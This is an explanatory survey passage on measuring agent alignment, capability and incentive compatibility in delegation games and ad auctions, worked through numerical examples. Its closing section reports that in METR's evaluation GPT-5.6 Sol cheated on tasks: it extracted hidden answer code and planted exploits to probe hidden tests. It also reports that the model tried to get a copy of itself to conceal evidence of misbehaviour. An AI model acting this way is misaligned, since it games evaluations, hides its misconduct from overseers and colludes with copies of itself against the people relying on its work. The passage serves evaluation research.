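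*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) removes the dilemma by studying language-model agents that can help others without losing anything themselves. An agent also loses nothing by withholding help, so it can have perfect individual capability while the group does badly. Any shortfall is then a failure to cooperate that incentives can't explain. Evidence that *aligned* agents form harmful groups is weaker. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several studies of groups of agents and acknowledges that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

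### A bound on the principals' regret

Sourbut and colleagues combine three of the measures in a bound on the principals' average regret. Let n be the number of principals, m̂ᵢ the size of principal i's utility and aᵢ its agent's individual alignment. Their bound is

regret ≤ (4K/n) Σm̂ᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + r*(w₀ − w_ε) + r*(1 − C)(w* − w₀) + R.

The number r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. For each pair, the exact conversion is the ratio rᵢ = m̂ᵢ/mᵢ, and r* lies between the smallest and largest of these ratios. In the route example, the ratios are 1/3 and 1 (the paper's worked example swaps them). A natural choice for r* is the principals' total size divided by the agents' total size, which here is 4/6, or about 0.67.

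1. The term with aᵢ covers misalignment between each principal and its own agent. An agent may undervalue the principals' best outcome and overvalue the actual one, so its misalignment counts twice. For the two cars, this term is 2 × (1 × 0.67 + 3 × 0.17), or 2.33.
2. The term with w₀ − w_ε covers the agents' mistakes. It is zero for cars that always choose their best route.
3. The term with 1 − C covers failures to cooperate. In the equilibrium, C is 0 and the cars' average is 1 below the best reachable, so this term is 0.67.
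4. The remainder R arises because the agents may weigh people differently from how the principals' welfare does. It is the average of (rᵢ − r*) times what agent i would gain from a move to the principals' best outcome. In that move, the first car loses 1 and the second gains 3, so R is also 0.67.

The bound is therefore 3.67, compared with an actual regret of 2.5. The bound rules out no possible regret here, because the passengers' average ranges from 1.5 to 5, so their regret can't exceed 3.5. Even if the cars chose the passengers' favourite outcome, the misalignment term would still allow a regret of 2.33.

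The terms also don't show how much each problem contributes to the actual loss. The first car's misalignment accounts for 1.33 of the bound, but correcting it alone would remove the whole loss. If the first car shared its passenger's preferences, it would avoid the autobahn whenever the second car took it. The second car would still always take it, so the passengers would get 5.

Improving the second car's alignment too could reintroduce some of the loss. The second passenger is indifferent between the routes when the first car takes the autobahn, and the first passenger is indifferent when the second car takes the beachfront. So when both cars are perfectly aligned, another equilibrium has the first car on the autobahn and the second on the beachfront, which gives the passengers only 3. This equilibrium depends on exact ties, but it shows that better individual alignment doesn't always improve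 the worst case.

### How much mistakes matter

The effect of mistakes depends on the game. If the cars' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the first takes the autobahn at least 90% of the time and the second at least 70%. They sometimes avoid each other by accident, so their average is between 3 and 3.3, no worse than in the equilibrium.

In other games, small mistakes can destroy almost all the value. Suppose two agents each choose plan A, B or C. Plan A yields 1 unless the other agent chooses B. Against B, an agent gets 0.01 from A, 0.009 from B and nothing from C. In all other cases, B and C yield nothing. Plan A is always best, and if both agents choose it, each gets the ideal payoff of 1. If both choose B, each gets 0.009, which is 90% of the 0.01 it could have had against B. Both agents therefore have a capability of 0.9, but they lose over 99% of the ideal payoff. Sourbut and colleagues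 prove that losses of this kind are possible at any positive level of error. They also give a better bound for games in which all approximate equilibria lie close to exact ones.

### What perfect scores guarantee

If every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and all agents have perfect individual and collective capability, the outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one principal better off without making another worse off. The principals' average welfare may still be below its maximum.

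Suppose two assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. A morning meeting is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, an afternoon meeting is worth 1 and 2, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. The morning gives the principals a higher average, 2 against 1.5. Now suppose the second assistant's utility is ten times its principal's. The assistants' payoffs are 3 and 10 in the morning and 1 and 20 in the afternoon, so fully cooperative assistants choose the afternoon. Any other outcome would be worse for the second principal, so the afternoon is Pareto-optimal, but the principals' average is 0.5 lower than in the morning.

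Each assistant has exactly its principal's preferences, so individual alignment is 1 for both. The loss comes entirely from the remainder R, which can be made zero if all the ratios rᵢ are equal or if the agents' collective alignment is perfect. When individual alignment is perfect, perfect collective alignment would mean that all the principals want the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all four problems as necessary and sufficient for good outcomes in general, but it is necessary only to guarantee them, since misaligned cars could still happen to choose the passengers' favourite outcome.

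The example also shows that collective capability depends on the scale of each assistant's utility, which is a weakness in the measure. If the assistants agreed on the morning, their collective capability would be 1 with the second assistant's utility on its principal's scale but 0.41 with it on the larger scale, although its preferences are the same on both. Sourbut and colleagues recognise that an artificial agent's utility may have no meaningful scale. They suggest thinking of cooperation as making Pareto improvements, and of the scale as describing whose gains the agents favour when they have to choose. Instructions from the principals or the rates at which agents exchange goods could determine the scale. On that view, the analyst has to find out how the agents trade off one another's gains before scoring how well they cooperate.

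The second principal gains from its assistant's larger scale, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. Delegation games leave this out because the principals don't act. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) analyses the game that principals play when each decides what to tell its agent. The temptation to misreport depends on how far the agent falls short of the best behaviour that some report could produce. This shortfall may be smaller than the agent's shortfall from the best behaviour of any kind. Across 60,000 random games, the two averaged 1.17 and 1.64. The temptation also depends on how the agent uses the report. Honesty is best in a second-price auction if the agent simply bids the reported value, but with certain learning agents it is best in a first-price auction.

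### Simulated delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues tested the four measures on random games with about ten possible outcomes. They varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. In each game, they found the outcomes consistent with the agents' scores and averaged the principals' payoffs over them. The principals did better as each measure rose, and low collective alignment limited their welfare even when the other scores were high.

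Sourbut and colleagues conclude that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which they attribute to coordination being easy when there are few outcomes. But they cite the gentler slope of the welfare curve as individual alignment rises. A gentler slope would normally mean that welfare depends less on alignment, so their ranking is doubtful. The simulations considered only definite actions, because no practical method finds every approximate equilibrium in which agents choose at random. No AI system played the games, so the results show what the definitions imply for random payoffs, not how real agents behave.

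In further simulations, Sourbut and colleagues used games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and held the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The overall pattern remained, but the bounds became looser in larger games and when the other measures were low. A rough calculation with normally distributed payoffs and individual alignment of 0.9 puts the misalignment term alone at about 40% of the range between the principals' worst and ideal payoffs for 10 outcomes, about 80% for 100, and nearly twice the range for 1,000. The bound loosens as outcomes are added because the Euclidean distance combines disagreements over all of them, and the bound has to allow for those disagreements being concentrated on the few outcomes that matter.

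They also simulated 100,000 games with fixed ratios between the principals' and agents' sizes. When the ratios were unequal, the principals could have regret even though their agents were perfectly aligned and achieved their own best average, as in the meeting example.

### Counting conflicts in a population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures misalignment in a population of people and AI systems, each of which has at most one goal on each issue. Any two goals have a conflict score from 0, for fully compatible, to 1, for mutually exclusive. Misalignment on an issue is the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals. If k mutually exclusive goals are equally common in a large population, this probability is about (k − 1)/k, or 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. In a population of two members with mutually exclusive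 goals, it is 1.

The measure accounts for how much each member cares about an issue by multiplying each pair's conflict by the square root of the product of their weights for that issue, then averaging over issues. In one example, a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system have a misalignment of 0.09 on groceries, where their goals nearly coincide. On household goods, misalignment is 0.42 because the shopper wants to avoid impulse purchases while the recommender tries to maximise spending. The overall score is 0.26.

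The separate scores are more informative than the average because they show that the same parties can agree on one issue and conflict on another. A single alignment score for the whole game would hide this. The method also doesn't require a complete payoff table or exactly one agent per principal.

However, averaging can hide a serious conflict. Kierans and colleagues also consider a self-driving car and a pedestrian on eight issues, including collisions, red lights and speed. If their goals conflict completely on every issue, the weighted score for pedestrian collisions is 0.70, but the average over all eight is 0.21. The average is lower because the pedestrian cares little about most of the other issues. Adding issues that nobody cares about would lower the average further.

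The score also depends on how many members of each kind the analyst includes. With 100 identical shoppers instead of one, misalignment on household goods falls from 0.42 to 0.02, even though every shopper still faces the same recommender. The score falls because most randomly chosen pairs are now two shoppers who agree. Kierans and colleagues list the lack of power relations among their model's limits, and this example shows that the omission can matter a lot.

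In the route example, their method shows where goals conflict but doesn't predict what the cars will do. Both passengers and the second car share a favourite outcome, while the first car has a different one. If these goals are mutually exclusive, half of the six pairs conflict, and the first car is involved in every conflict. But in the equilibrium both cars take the autobahn, which is nobody's goal. Predicting that requires the payoffs and strategies of a delegation game. If the first car adopted its passenger's goal, the population's misalignment would be 0, even if the cars failed to reach the outcome everyone wanted.

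## Can these quantities be estimated from observed behaviour?

Each measure compares what happened with something that didn't, so an analyst who only observes behaviour sees just one side of the comparison. Calculating the principal's regret also requires the payoff from a better-aligned agent or a better contract, and calculating the deviation gain requires the agent's payoff from an action it didn't take.

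Suppose the principal in the worker example always pays a bonus of 0.5 and sees four projects in five succeed. It can calculate its own payoff, 0.40, but it can't tell what effort costs the worker or how close the worker is to choosing lower effort. If it varies the bonus, it will find that no projects succeed when the bonus is below 0.125, 40% succeed between 0.125 and 0.5, and 80% succeed from 0.5 upwards. A worker that always takes its best action is indifferent at each switch, so low effort must cost 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05, and high effort must cost 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 more than low effort. The principal can use these costs to calculate the slack at any bonus.

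To learn this, the principal had to offer some bad contracts and assume the worker responded perfectly. If the worker kept exerting high effort out of goodwill until the bonus fell to 0.4, the principal would estimate the additional cost at 0.16 instead of 0.20.

| Measure | What the analyst doesn't observe | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's regret | The principal's payoff under the benchmark | The principal's payoffs from other actions or contracts |
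| Incentive slack and deviation gain | The agent's payoff from other actions | The agent's values and costs, and the results of other actions |
| Agent's regret over many rounds | The agent's payoff from the best fixed action | The agent's values, and the other agents' behaviour in each round |
| Cost of near-best responses | The principal's payoff from actions the agent might take by mistake | Both parties' payoffs from every action |
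| Worst-equilibrium welfare | Behaviour in equilibria that didn't occur | Every agent's payoff from every combination of actions |

### Sampling types and searching for misreports

Balcan and colleagues' method estimates the most an agent can gain by misreporting when it doesn't know the other agents' reports. The designer must know the mechanism's rules and have a sample of the agents' types. In the two-bidder first-price auction, the maximum gain is 1/4.

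1. The designer chooses a true type and a false report for one agent from a finite grid.
2. For each sample of the other agents' types, the designer calculates what the agent would gain from the false report, and then averages these gains.
3. The designer repeats this for every pair of types on the grid and takes the largest average.
4. The designer adds an error term to get an upper limit on the true gain that holds with high probability.

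In one example, a bidder values the item at 1, the sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the grid of candidate bids is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best bid on the grid is 0.5, which wins two of the four auctions and earns 0.25 on average. A bid just above 0.4 wins the same two auctions at a lower price and earns almost 0.30, so the grid misses almost 0.05 of the gain.

The grid does much worse if the rival bids are all between 0.775 and 0.85. A bid of 0.75 then never wins, and a bid of 1 always wins but leaves no profit. The estimated gain is zero, although a bid just above 0.85 would earn almost 0.15. Balcan and colleagues therefore need the sampled bids to be well spread out, and they prove that this is very likely if the distribution of values has no sharp peaks.

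One part of the error term covers what the grid might miss, and a finer grid reduces it at the price of more computation. The other part covers the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and only more data reduces it. With N samples and n agents, this part is

2√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((1/(2N)) ln(2n/p)),

where p is the acceptable probability that the limit fails. The number d, called the pseudo-dimension, measures how complicated the agent's payoff is as a function of the other agents' types. It is 2 for a first-price auction of one item. With two bidders and p = 0.05, this part of the error term is about 0.15 for 10,000 samples and 0.018 for a million. The actual error may be much smaller, because the formula has to cover every possible distribution of types.

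Selling several items together makes estimation much harder. When two bidders can bid on any bundle, each additional item multiplies the main term in the error bound by about 9, so the designer needs about 81 times as many samples for the same accuracy. The grid of types to try also grows quickly, since three items form seven bundles, and ten possible values for each bundle give 10 million types.

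Balcan and colleagues don't try to estimate the largest gain for an agent that knows the other agents' reports, because a sample may not include the rare case that determines it.

The method also needs samples of types, but a designer usually sees only reports. In the first-price auction, bidders in equilibrium bid half their values, so their bids lie between 0 and 0.5. A designer who mistook these bids for values would estimate the largest gain at 0.125, half the true figure. The method is more suitable when agents have had no reason to misreport. Balcan and colleagues suggest that advertising exchanges could use it to predict how much switching to first-price auctions would compromise incentive compatibility. An exchange that had been running second-price auctions could sample truthful bids.

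### Changing the bids and watching the result

An advertiser knows its own value but may not know the auction's rules. Balcan and colleagues note that in 2018 Lahaie and colleagues developed estimation tools for buyers in this position. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) describes an A/B experiment in which the buyer submits different bids in comparable auctions and compares its average payoffs. The experiment requires only black-box access, meaning the buyer can submit bids and see the results but not the rules.

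Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.8 and faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Bid as a multiple of value | Bid | Average payoff, first-price | Average payoff, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The buyer can conclude that halving its bid would gain it 0.16 in the first auction, and that none of these changes would help it in the second. It doesn't need to know its rival's values or how the auctioneer sets prices.

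A test that covers only one auction at a time can miss a buyer's incentive to bid below its true value. Suppose a second-price auctioneer uses today's bid as the buyer's reserve price tomorrow, the least it must pay if it wins. A buyer that bids its true value of 0.8 today earns 0.32 today and nothing tomorrow. If it bids 0.4 today and its true value tomorrow, it earns 0.24 each day, or 0.16 more in total. The A/B experiment has a version for auctions in which bids affect later reserve prices.

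The buyer also has to decide which bids to try. If it tried only a bid of three-quarters of its value in the first-price auction, it would estimate the gain as 0.12 instead of 0.16. If it tried dozens of bids, it would have little data on each. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* gives an algorithm that chooses the alternative bids to minimise the error in the estimated gain.

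An advertising platform can run similar tests by simulation. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) studies a system that first selects some ads and then holds an auction among them. The test multiplies one ad's bid by ten factors from 0.2 to 2 and checks whether an ad that passes the first stage at one bid also passes at every higher bid tested. The paper applies this test to 1,000 ads in each of 1,000 auctions on two public datasets, and to 700 ads per auction on industrial data.

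This property is necessary but not sufficient for incentive compatibility. A first-price auction has the property, since a higher bid never loses an auction that a lower bid would have won, yet a bidder who bids truthfully earns nothing. A complete test must also check prices.

In *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, Milionis and Pires (2026) study how many trials a black-box test needs when each bidder has a single private value. They measure a mechanism's distance from incentive compatibility by the share of bid combinations whose results would have to change. Their basic test fixes the other bids at random, tries two bids for one bidder, and rejects the mechanism if the higher bid gets less. To detect a distance of ε among n bidders, the test needs a number of trials roughly proportional to n/ε, and they prove that no test can do much better.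 They also extend the test to prices.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, testing with 10 bidders and a distance of 1% takes about 1,000 trials. But if only one combination of bids is faulty, the number of trials needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of bidders. With 30 bidders who can each bid high or low, there are about a billion combinations. A mechanism that passes is therefore likely to have few faults, but a bidder might still gain a great deal from one of them.

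### Inferring values from low regret

An auction platform, unlike an advertiser, knows the rules and everyone's bids, but it doesn't know what a click is worth to each advertiser. It can still calculate how many clicks a different bid would have bought and at what price, provided that rivals would not have reacted. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, use such calculations to infer advertisers' values. They assume that each advertiser has low ordinary regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned it much more than the bids it made, which is a weaker assumption than equilibrium.

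Suppose an advertiser got 10 clicks for $8. A higher fixed bid would have bought 14 clicks for $16, and a lower one 6 clicks for $4. If the advertiser has no regret, the 4 additional clicks were worth no more than the additional $8, so a click is worth at most $2 to it. Bidding lower would have saved $4 but lost 4 clicks, so a click is worth at least $1. If the analyst allows for regret of up to $1 in total, the range widens to between $0.75 and $2.25.

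In general, let v be the value of a click, and let ΔP and ΔC be the changes in the average number of clicks and in average cost from switching to some fixed bid. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if

v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

for every fixed bid. Bids that would have bought more clicks set upper limits on v, and bids that would have bought fewer set lower limits. Sometimes no value satisfies all the limits with ε = 0. If the two alternatives in the example had cost $12 and $1, a click would have to be worth at most $1 and at least $1.75. The smallest regret that removes the contradiction is $1.50, at a value of $1.375. To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues similarly choose the value that gives the smallest regret, although they measure regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

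Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids frequently. In a typical account, the inferred regret was close to zero for about 30% of the ads and spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% for the rest. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values. The researchers suggest that the advertisers were still learning how to bid for the ads with higher regret.

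However, the method can't independently test whether regret is low, because the analyst chooses each value to make regret as small as possible. Suppose a click was really worth $3 to the first advertiser in the example. Buying the 4 additional clicks would then have earned it another $4 ($12 in value minus $8 in cost), but the analyst would infer that a click was worth between $1 and $2 and that the advertiser had no regret. The inferred regret is therefore a lower limit on the true regret.

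### A test with known values

Nekipelov and colleagues couldn't check their estimates, because they didn't know the advertisers' true values. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) uses data from the pair's earlier experiment, in which 120 people played advertisers. Nisan and Noti had assigned each player a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Groups of five competed in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Half the groups used the VCG payment rule, under which truthful bidding is always best, and half used the generalised second-price rule (GSP) that search engines commonly use.

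The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often over time. In the second half of the game, players with the highest value earned within 6% of what their best fixed bid would have earned, while players with the lowest value earned less than half of what theirs would have. These low-value players tended to overbid, perhaps because sensible bidding kept putting them in the worst advertising positions and they wanted to win.

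The regret method had a root-mean-square error of 23.4% under VCG, the same as averaging each player's bids. Under GSP its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium, though only the difference from 30.6% was statistically significant. The weaker behavioural assumption therefore didn't make the estimates less accurate.

The errors were much larger for players with low values. Under VCG, they were about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Under GSP, the method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. It inferred from these players' overbidding that clicks were worth more to them, so it also underestimated their regret. Reward learning has the same problem when it uses a wrong model of behaviour and infers false preferences from a person's mistakes.

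Nisan and Noti suggest two corrections. The first divides each estimate by the average bias for players in the same position, but they calculated this bias from the true values, which an analyst wouldn't normally have. The second averages all possible values, giving more weight to those with less regret. It improved accuracy significantly and needs only the observed bids.

### Why capability is harder to infer than alignment

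In delegation games, the analyst has to estimate both what agents want and how well they perform. Sourbut and colleagues tested such estimates on 100 randomly generated games with between 10 and 10,000 possible outcomes. They assumed the analyst sees a sample of outcomes, along with the payoffs of every agent and principal. Their estimates of individual and collective alignment were far more accurate than their estimates of capability.

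The analyst can estimate alignment by comparing payoffs across the outcomes in the sample, but estimating capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, which an agent with a fixed level of skill may never show. An analyst who observes agents only when they cooperate, or only when they act alone, also can't tell how well they would do in the other case.

Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst observes both kinds of behaviour and that no payoff is negative. To estimate an agent's capability, they divide each of its observed payoffs by the highest payoff it was observed to get when the other agents took the same actions, then take the lowest ratio. For collective capability, they divide the lowest observed average payoff by the highest. With enough data, these ratios give upper limits on capability, which may be far above the true values.

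In the route example, suppose one car always takes the autobahn and the other always takes the beachfront. The second car gets 2 every time, although it could get 3 by switching. Its true capability is 0, but the estimate is 2/2 = 1 because the analyst has never seen it do better. If the analyst once saw it take the autobahn, the estimate would fall only to 2/3. If both cars always took the autobahn, their average payoff would be 3, and their estimated collective capability would be 1, although the true value is 0.

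Alignment estimates can also be wrong if the sample leaves out important outcomes. If the analyst never saw both cars take the beachfront, the first car's estimated alignment with its passenger would be 0 instead of 0.33. But alignment was easier to recover mainly because the experiment supplied everyone's payoffs. An analyst studying a real AI system would first have to infer what it is trying to achieve, often from the same behaviour that reveals its competence. For example, an agent that takes the beachfront might prefer it or might have misjudged the traffic.

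### Scoring a language model that cheats

When a language model plays a game with payoffs specified by the experimenter, the experimenter can calculate its regret in the same way as for the people in the advertising experiment. A delegated task such as writing software has no specified payoffs, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as success.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon measures capability, not the principal's regret, but it raises the same question about what to compare with what.

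METR detected a higher rate of cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In other cases, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

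| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, which is one reason the middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

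An example shows how the scoring rule can change the result this much. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, of which 30 succeed without cheating, 30 fail without cheating and 40 involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involve cheating, and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success. Depending on the rule, these tasks are therefore beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

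The best rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A principal that needs working software gets nothing from a program that only fools the tests, so counting cheating as failure comes closest to measuring the principal's payoff. Even this may overstate the payoff if the principal relies on the faulty program. An evaluator who wants to know what the model could have done honestly has to estimate how the 40 attempts would have gone without cheating. The honest success rate could be from 30% to 70%. Discarding the 40 attempts assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard.

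METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. All three scoring rules depend on detecting the cheating, since an undetected case counts as an ordinary success. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that such problems were visible, but said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of them, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.
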